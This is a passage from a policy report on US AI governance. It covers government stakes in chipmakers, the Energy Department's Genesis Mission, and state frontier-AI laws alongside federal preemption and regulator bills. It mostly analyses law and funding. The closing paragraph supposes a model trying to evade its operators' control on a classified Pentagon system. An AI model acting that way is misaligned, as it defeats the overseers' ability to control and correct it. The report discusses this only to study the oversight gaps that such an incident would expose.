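| Nvidia's H200 chip, December 2025 | 25% of the value of sales to China | Permission to sell a much more powerful chip to approved customers |
| xLight, December 2025 | Shares in return for up to $150 million, under a preliminary agreement | CHIPS Act money to develop lasers for chipmaking machines |

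Of the three deals, the one with MP Materials best fits a security explanation. Missiles and fighter jets need rare earth magnets, China dominates the supply, and the Pentagon used its money to get a new magnet factory built. The Intel deal fits least well, because the Commerce Department dropped production conditions in return for shares. The investment in xLight falls between the two, because its lasers could reduce dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment but may take years to work at commercial scale.

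Chip sales to China are the strongest evidence against a security motive. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, saying the chip could help China build supercomputers. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the chip. He said he had first asked for 20%. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308.

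A payment to the US Treasury does not reduce any risk that the H20 would strengthen China's armed forces, and without that risk the government had little reason to restrict the chip. Lutnick argued that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. He may be right, but that is a reason to allow the sales rather than to charge a fee for them.

The payments also raised legal questions, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export control law bars officials from charging for licence applications. Nvidia told investors in late August that the government had not published any rule requiring the 15% payments.

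Officials used a different method for the more powerful H200. In January 2026 they required the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to pass through the United States for testing before going to China. Trump then put a 25% tariff on such chips as they entered the country. He used a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security, although these chips were on their way to Chinese customers. Although the tariff was formally an exceptional use of a security power, in practice it raised money from exports that the government had previously blocked.

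### Industrial policy or state capitalism?

Greg Ip, the Wall Street Journal's chief economics commentator, saw a move towards state capitalism, in which the state guides the decisions of privately owned companies. Scott Lincicome, a trade lawyer at the free-market Cato Institute, warned that Intel would increasingly make decisions for political rather than commercial reasons. He also worried that Intel's competitors might lose customers who wanted to please the government.

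Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, compared the stake to a sovereign wealth fund (a state investment fund like Norway's) and expected more deals. Senator Bernie Sanders, who usually opposes Trump, supported the stake because he thought taxpayers deserved a return on subsidies. In TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson argued that the deal would not lead to "corporate statism" because Trump had usually been hands-off and the government would not run Intel.

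The written terms support Hutcheson's view, but the way the government got them supports Ip and Lincicome. A president can influence a company without a board seat if he can threaten its chief executive's job and withhold promised grants. Shapiro's hint about customers was an early sign that the government might use its influence to help Intel. CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple* reports that Intel's shares jumped in 2026 after Trump announced on social media that the company was working with Apple to make chips in the United States. In the same post, he boasted that the government's stake was worth $60 billion.

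The deal can therefore fairly be described as state capitalism in its method and industrial policy in its aim. Securitization explains the deal less well. Officials justified it on security grounds, but a civilian department negotiated it and owns the shares, and the military part of the money came from an award that Biden made before October 2024.

### What the stake means for AI oversight

Intel mainly makes processors, and its shares give the government no control over any AI model, so the deal cannot show whether oversight of AI moved from civilian bodies to security agencies. It is more useful as evidence of how Lutnick's department pressures companies, as it did again with Anthropic ten months later.

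The stake also created a conflict of interest at the Commerce Department, which decides what chip technology companies may sell abroad. Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, so stricter export controls could reduce the value of the department's shares. The department's AI testing centre has no such conflict with the models it tests, but it would if the government took a similar stake in an AI developer.

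## Does the Genesis Mission bring frontier AI into the national laboratories?

The Genesis Mission brings frontier AI into the national laboratories, but so far mainly as a product that companies supply. President Trump launched the programme in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. A year later the Energy Department had chosen almost 300 research projects, most of them apparently civilian. The department had not finished its largest AI supercomputer by mid-2026, and both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's main budget request.

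### The November 2025 order

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), the executive order Trump signed on 24 November, describes the United States as being in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The accompanying press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (White House, 2025), names a different model, the Apollo Program. Both were huge government projects driven by rivalry with an enemy, but the Manhattan Project was a secret weapons programme under the Army, while Apollo was run publicly by a civilian agency.

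The order's main product is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to link the government's supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. If a chemist wanted a better battery material, for example, a model trained on decades of federal data would suggest compounds, a supercomputer would simulate them, and robots would make and test the most promising ones. The results would go back to the model to improve its next suggestions.

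Trump asked for "domain-specific" foundation models, such as one for materials or one for biology, and for AI agents to run experiments. He did not ask the laboratories to build a general-purpose model to compete with ChatGPT or Claude.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days (22 February 2026) | Identify the computing power available, including from companies |
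| 120 days (24 March 2026) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days (22 July 2026) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 days (21 August 2026) | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| One year (24 November 2026) | Send the president the first annual report |

Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the order, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides "general leadership", as Tech Policy Press reported. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the mission day to day.

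Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies no special role in directing the mission. The mission's annual reports reach him through Kratsios and the budget director, whereas President Biden had AI testing reports sent through his national security adviser.

The rules on access are stricter than those of an ordinary research programme. Wright must run the platform under the government's standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. He must also set "the highest standards of vetting" for its users, and outside partners must obey export controls. For companies, he must write policies on who owns and can sell inventions, including those from experiments directed by AI. These rules protect the platform and its data from theft. Trump set no comparable rules for testing whether the new models could cause harm.

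That omission matters most in biology. LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that AI, large datasets and automated laboratories can speed up dangerous as well as useful research, and saw the order as a chance to modernise federal oversight of such research. The laboratories are doing some safety work themselves. According to *Genesis Mission*, published by ALCF, the computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, a consortium called ModCon is developing evaluation and safety tools for the mission's models.

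### A department with two jobs

The Energy Department is a civilian department that makes nuclear weapons. Congress took control of the atomic programme away from the Army in 1946 and gave it to a civilian commission, whose laboratories and factories the department later inherited. The department now has 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to its weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Most of the others do research on subjects from particle physics to batteries and publish the results.

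Gil's own office is on the open-research side of the department. In *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (Gil, 2025), the department describes it as the country's largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences. But the NNSA, on the weapons side, had about $24 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with about $8 billion for the Office of Science.

The department or laboratory in charge of a project does not reliably indicate whether the project is military. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 Genesis projects. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) describes these projects as covering fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. A single laboratory can also do both military and civilian work. The NNSA (2026) is planning two supercomputers at Los Alamos called Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will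 build with Nvidia chips. Mission is for classified weapons work and Vision is for open science.

### Los Alamos and the data centre sites

Frontier models reached the weapons laboratories ten months before Trump's order. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at all three NNSA laboratories. The planned uses included basic science, protecting the power grid and reducing the risk of nuclear war, and Los Alamos intended to move Venado to a classified network. The Energy Department was already testing models for nuclear risks, but installing one for scientists to use also makes the laboratory a customer of a company whose models the department may have to judge.

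The plan to put private data centres on federal land also came before Genesis. In January 2025, a week before he left office, Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites. Trump's Energy Department listed 16 possible sites that April and chose four in July: the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The last three have made nuclear materials, including for weapons.

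These sites have room, good power connections and, in some cases, space for new reactors. The department wanted companies to pay for the data centres and run them, so the offer looks mostly like industrial policy. One recent step is closer to the weapons programme. The NNSA selected the contractor Amentum for an AI data centre and energy project at Savannah River, according to a department announcement listed in the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). But the NNSA may have acted only as landlord, since it now runs the site.

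### Agreements with 24 organisations

On 18 December 2025 the Energy Department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia, AMD and Palantir. Such memoranda set out what each side hopes to do and are usually not binding. Google DeepMind offered all 17 laboratories its "AI co-scientist", which proposes research hypotheses. Anthropic offered them Claude and help from its engineers.

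Ten weeks later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A physicist who had built an experiment around Claude could have lost access to the model for reasons unrelated to the research.

The department has since put more effort into open-weight models, which a laboratory can keep and run for as long as it likes. In May 2026 the start-up Reflection AI became "the AI model provider at the U.S. National Labs", according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Meta reported in July that its models were powering some of the first projects, including work with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

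In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched its own series of open-weight models for science, beginning with Genesis-Science-1. It is building the model with Arcee AI, an American company whose largest earlier model had 400 billion parameters. The new model will be in the trillion-parameter class, which only the largest developers used to build. It will train on exercises that imitate real laboratory work, such as repairing old Fortran code or restarting a simulation that stopped halfway. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1*, people will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and resources, and the model will not get "blanket access to DOE systems".

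Genesis-Science-1 is the closest thing yet to a government frontier model, but the government is not training it. Arcee AI writes in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) that it has "secured the compute" and will train the model itself. The laboratories supply problems, data and expert judgement. Arcee planned to release the weights to everyone, including foreign scientists and armies, by the end of 2026, whereas the Manhattan Project kept its work secret.

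An open release also makes it more important to test the model beforehand. Arcee and Argonne describe controls on what the model can do inside a laboratory, but not tests of whether an outsider could use it to develop a chemical or biological weapon. The department has the specialists for such tests and could run them without announcing it.

### Could the laboratories train a frontier model?

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two AI supercomputers for Argonne, which it would build with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice would have 100,000. The partners advertised a combined speed of 2,200 exaflops, or 2,200 billion billion operations per second. That is 20 petaflops per chip, which a Blackwell reaches only with very low-precision numbers and a method that skips zeros. The speed is about an eighth as high for the 16-bit arithmetic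 common in training.

A fairer comparison is how long each machine would take to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a model. The estimates below assume 16-bit arithmetic and chips running at 40% of their top speed, which is typical of a well-managed training run.

| Machine | Chips | Status | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
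| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | Running since 2024 | About 3 years |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | In development, July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | In development, July 2026 | About 12 days |
| Colossus, xAI | About 200,000, mostly Nvidia H100 | Running in early 2025 | About 15 days |
| Project Rainier, Amazon (for Anthropic) | Nearly 500,000 Trainium2 | Running in October 2025 | About 9 days |

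On paper, then, Solstice could train a 2025 frontier model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, which would occupy Solstice for two months. Venado is far too small to train such a model, but it is large enough to run a finished one for thousands of scientists.

The difficulty is timing, since Solstice would roughly match machines that companies were already using in 2025. In July 2026 the ALCF still described both Solstice and Equinox as "in early stages of development", although the department had expected Equinox to be ready by then. Meanwhile, Anthropic had reserved up to a million of Google's AI chips in October 2025, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026.

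Argonne already runs a very large machine, Aurora, which can do more than 10^18 operations per second. That figure is for the high-precision arithmetic that physicists need for simulations, so it cannot be compared directly with the advertised speeds of AI chips. Aurora also has many other users, and a two-month training run across the whole machine would delay research on climate, materials and fusion.

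The laboratories will also share the new capacity with companies. In the same month the department announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. An official told Reuters that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. This gets machines built faster than Congress would fund them, but it gives companies a claim on government facilities.

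The laboratories will probably keep using company models for general work and train smaller ones for particular sciences. Their own staff also describe the plan this way. In training slides from July 2026, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) asked researchers what ten-year problem they could solve in two years with 200 people, exascale computing and "unlimited frontier AI". Frontier AI appears there as a resource for researchers to use, not as something for the laboratory to invent.

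### Money, projects and results

Trump's order came with no new money. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at its own laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The following summer, the White House committed more than $5 billion to expand the mission, with more than 15 agencies participating (Smith, 2026, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*). Industry has promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for AI. Such gifts are usually worth less than they sound, because it costs Google, for example, much less than $40 million to provide $40 million of AI tokens and cloud credits.

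The Pentagon was "on track" to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to the AIP newsletter. If the White House's $5 billion includes both years' commitments, the military share is about 30%. This funding is some evidence of securitization, though much of the 2027 sum depends on Congress.

Lawmakers have been less enthusiastic than the agencies. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft in November included at most $467.8 million for Genesis work. By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion today. Gil also wants Congress to write the mission into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science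 and tech push* (2026), since a later president could otherwise end it with a signature.

The Department of Energy published 26 challenges in February 2026, and in July it chose the first 278 projects, which involve 142 universities, 157 companies and all but one of the national laboratories. The largest, on AI and nuclear energy, gets $60 million over three years. By October the total had reached 297, and 12 of the projects had won $159 million for a second phase. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes them. One team will build a digital copy of a fusion device so operators can test settings safely. Others will study the particles inside atomic nuclei, look for geothermal heat, or extract rare earths from American sources. A project led by Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, will design chips that survive radiation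 and extreme cold. Satellites and missiles both need such chips, but the department gives space and scientific uses as the reason.

It is too early to judge the science, because most teams have had their money for only a few months. The department has unveiled the platform, but Gil told Wilkinson that it would still take "a huge amount of effort" to make old datasets usable by AI. The official goal is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" (McKenzie, 2025). There is no agreed way to measure this, and AI could easily double the number of papers without doubling the number of useful discoveries.

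Some scientists are more worried about what the mission replaces. Critics told Axios that the administration's ambitions were hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis. If the reports are right, the mission is displacing other physics and chemistry research, not work on bias, privacy or workers' rights.

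### A state AI project?

There is a serious case that Genesis is the start of a state AI project. Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project and put "Security" in the platform's name. Weapons laboratories take part, users must pass vetting, and the government is offering guarded land for private data centres. Gil also used the language of survival when he told staff, according to the Argonne slides, "Let's act like our lives depend on our execution (because they do)."

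Genesis does not include the secure site for researchers that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 or the race to AGI that the China commission recommended. The companies keep their researchers, their best models and most of their computing power. Congress has offered less than half the funding the White House requested, and Trump used no emergency powers. The Energy Department began writing "Super Intelligence" in its press releases in autumn 2026 because Trump had ordered that all AI be renamed, but the projects were still about fusion and enzymes.

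The Genesis Mission is better described as a science programme with a patriotic title and a good deal of industrial policy. It gives American chipmakers and AI start-ups a prestigious customer, and Arcee argues openly that laboratories should care which country's laws apply to the company behind a model. The main reservation about this description is that the Department of Energy could use the same platform for weapons research with little outward change. Simulating a warhead takes many of the same skills and machines as simulating a fusion reactor, and the department publishes very little about how it uses AI in classified work.

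Foreign scientists may be the first to notice a change of direction. In June 2026 the department started a $1 billion research effort with Japan, in which joint teams will begin with laboratory systems run by AI and robots, according to the Potomac Officers Club. A month later the House passed a defence bill that would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public areas of every national laboratory, including those that do only open science. The Senate could still remove that provision.

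## Do state AI laws and the preemption fight count against securitization?

State AI laws are the strongest American evidence against securitization. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. In 2025 Congress twice declined to preempt such laws (override them with federal law), although supporters of preemption warned that state rules would help China. By December 2026 members of Congress had written three bills for a civilian AI regulator. But none has passed, and no state can control how the military and intelligence agencies use AI.

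### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried to pass a stricter law than the one it ended up with. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and eventually hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, less than a month before President Biden signed his national security memorandum.

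Newsom thought SB 1047 was too stringent and too uniform, according to the news report *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. He asked a group of AI researchers for an alternative, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and independent scrutiny. Wiener then rewrote another bill, SB 53, to require more transparency. New York's legislature had just passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and a Republican had proposed a similar bill in Michigan. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that all three bills departed from some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers.

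Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act's original text would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
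|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
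| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general |

SB 53 restored some of what President Trump ended when he revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110. Wiener used the order's computing threshold and a similar list of dangers, and added serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that California counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

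California's approach was less like securitization than Biden's on two of the six tests, legal powers and secrecy. Biden had relied on a Korean War defence statute, and his officials kept developers' answers confidential. California made SB 53 part of its business law and told companies to publish their safety frameworks. Incident reports are confidential, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, has to publish an anonymised summary every year.

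SB 53 is a modest law, though. Developers do not have to let outsiders test their models, and no state official can stop a release. It also leaves out bias and privacy, so it mostly covers dangers that interest security agencies. States deal with discrimination separately. California applied its rules against job discrimination to automated hiring systems in October 2025, and Illinois did something similar in January 2026.

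Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when it enacted SB 315 in 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. AEI usually favours free markets, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The attempts to override the states

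California's expert report and New York's bill came while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation (PYMNTS, 2025). The House had already passed the ban. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied it to federal broadband money, and Marsha Blackburn briefly accepted a five-year version before leading the effort to remove it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the ban. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it on 1 July 2025, many Republicans were defending states' rights, or state laws that protect children and musicians. The vote therefore doesn't show that senators wanted stricter rules for frontier models.

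In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to put preemption in the annual defence bill. Trump supported them and warned that China would easily catch up if states kept making their own rules. The leaders probably chose the defence bill mainly because Congress passes one every year, so their choice is only weak evidence of a security motive. Opposition from both parties kept preemption out, which left the states' civilian AI laws in place. The bill that passed in December did include rules on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

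Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list the laws he considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose leftover money from a $42 billion broadband programme, and other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law.

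An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule in January.

Trump wrote in the order that the United States was in a race with adversaries, but his reasons for issuing it were mostly economic. He complained that 50 sets of rules were hard for companies, especially start-ups, to follow, and that some states regulated business beyond their borders. He declared no emergency and used no defence statute. The order relies on lawsuits and grant conditions, which are ordinary tools of federal pressure, so it does not meet the test of exceptional powers.

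In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for a federal AI law. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* describes their seven pillars, which included child safety, energy costs, copyright and free speech. Officials wanted Congress to preempt state laws they considered burdensome, and they opposed a new federal body to regulate AI. They argued that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. They also wanted national security agencies to have the expertise to understand frontier models. These recommendations would have removed state rules for developers and strengthened the security agencies without creating a civilian regulator, if Congress had adopted them.

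In its best-known case over a state AI law, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination in April 2026. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law, and in May they replaced it with a narrower one. This displaced a civil concern, but officials objected to the law's politics, as with the AI Action Plan's changes to federal guidance, and did not claim that it endangered security.

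Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model that April changed the White House's priorities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. He slightly overstates the dismissal, since the AI Action Plan had kept tests for such risks, but his account supports the view that the preemption campaign began as deregulation.

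### Congress drafts a civilian regulator

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, federal law would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) describes this as a way to "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also give the Commerce Department's testing centre up to $100 million a year, compared with $15 million at the time by the office's count.

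Cybersecurity Dive reported that Democrats criticised the draft's preemption and Republicans thought regulation could hurt innovation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, argued in a report carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock considered the draft the best federal plan so far for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful overall.

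Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption and introduced the revised draft in July as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The new version would stop states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would not affect state laws on privacy, children or consumer protection. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the change won over Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had objected to the earlier draft.

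A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would license private organisations to assess the largest developers. If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or release. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary would have to explain each order in writing, Congress would receive it, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing and then in court.

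In June 2026, by contrast, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forced two Anthropic models off the market with a private letter. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. That would keep the Pentagon and the NSA from restricting models on those grounds, though an official could still give a different reason, such as export control.

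The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also shows the weakness of a law that depends on one department. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the commerce secretary alone would choose the under secretary, whereas the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The author thinks this may be an oversight left from the June draft, which gave most of the same duties to the head of the testing centre.

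In the same month as the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced a bill to require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Newsom had vetoed the shutdown requirement in California, but members of both parties were now proposing it in Congress.

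In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would require AI companies to take reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A coalition including ARI, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies replied that Congress should set a minimum standard and let states go further (ARI, 2026).

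Anthropic also gave lawmakers a confidential draft, which Politico obtained. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would also preempt some state laws. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than before to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible policies it had advocated openly since June. The company had an obvious interest in limiting a power the government had just used against it, though clear limits would also protect its competitors from arbitrary decisions.

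### The December 2026 bills

By early December, lawmakers had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was now sponsoring without Obernolte. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

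| Proposal | Federal oversight | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, 2025 | None | Blocks most state AI regulation |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Published safety frameworks | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private assessors; emergency orders | Overrides rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
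| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private assessors; power to block models; no binding safety standards | Keeps stronger laws |
| MONITOR Act | Private assessors; approval needed before release | Keeps stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; power to block models | Keeps stronger laws |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, and developers would be liable for some of the harm their models caused to others. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. The draft's emphasis on loss of control is close to what AI safety researchers wanted in 2023.

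The sponsors of a bipartisan outline for AI safety legislation mention security but don't give it priority. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs listing national security as a concern alongside public safety and critical infrastructure. Her main argument is that "no industry gets to police itself". Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, stressed that Utah and other states could still adopt their own safeguards.

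These bills are far from becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help, but President Trump could veto whatever they pass. Even if he signed the SAFE AI Act early in 2027, its main protections would not apply until the second half of 2028, because most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the NSA could keep deciding which models qualify for the government's voluntary review.

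### Innovation and China

Opponents of state AI laws talked mostly about innovation and the cost of complying with many different rules. CSIS attributes the federal government's opposition to a fear of overregulation. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the free-market Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state rules would be costly, confusing and self-defeating. This argument does not depend on a foreign enemy and would apply equally to state laws on food labels or data privacy.

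Others used China to make the same case more urgent. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that confusing state policies would amount to "shooting ourselves in the foot" in what some call an AI cold war. He counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills nationwide, including about 130 in New York. But most bills never become law, and many of those that do concern narrow subjects such as deepfakes. A fairer measure is the burden of the laws states have passed. Requiring companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework is unlikely to decide a race with China.

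The China argument was what securitization theory calls a securitizing move, but Congress did not accept it. Supporters of preemption used it in the summer and autumn of 2025 and lost both times. They also asked for less government, while securitization usually gives the state more power. Judged by threat language, the preemption fight is evidence that some politicians tried and failed to treat AI regulation as a security problem.

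If the Senate had accepted the ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, deregulation would have removed the civilian rules and given the security agencies more influence by default. Biden's reporting duty had already gone, so no American law would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents. A year later, the government would have overseen frontier models mainly through voluntary programmes involving the Commerce Department and the NSA, and through Lutnick's export controls.

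Preemption most endangers civilian oversight when Congress overrides state laws without replacing them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden parts of three state laws but given a civilian department stronger powers than any of those states had. The 2025 ban and the White House's March 2026 recommendations offered no such powers in return. The trend since then has favoured civilian oversight, because the latest bills would add a federal regulator and let states do more. Britain has no equivalent of state laws to fall back on, and its government turned to a cybersecurity bill when its promised AI bill did not appear.

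### What states cannot reach

States have little power over the federal government's use of AI. The US Constitution bars them from regulating how federal agencies do their work, so California cannot inspect a model on a classified network, see the NSA's test results or review the Pentagon's contracts. It could not have stopped Lutnick from ordering Anthropic's models off the market or settled the company's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

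California's legislators accepted this limit in SB 53 by excluding lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors did the same. If an intelligence agency lawfully used a model to attack a foreign power grid, California law would not require the developer to treat that as a catastrophic risk. Developers can also redact their public documents to protect national security.

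Incidents on classified networks are harder to report to the state. If a model tried to evade its operators' control on a Pentagon system, the same fault might exist in the version sold to the public, which California regulates. But if the details were classified, an employee who sent them to the state could be committing a federal crime. If the Pentagon had told the developer what happened, the developer could look for the fault in its civilian version and report what it found there.
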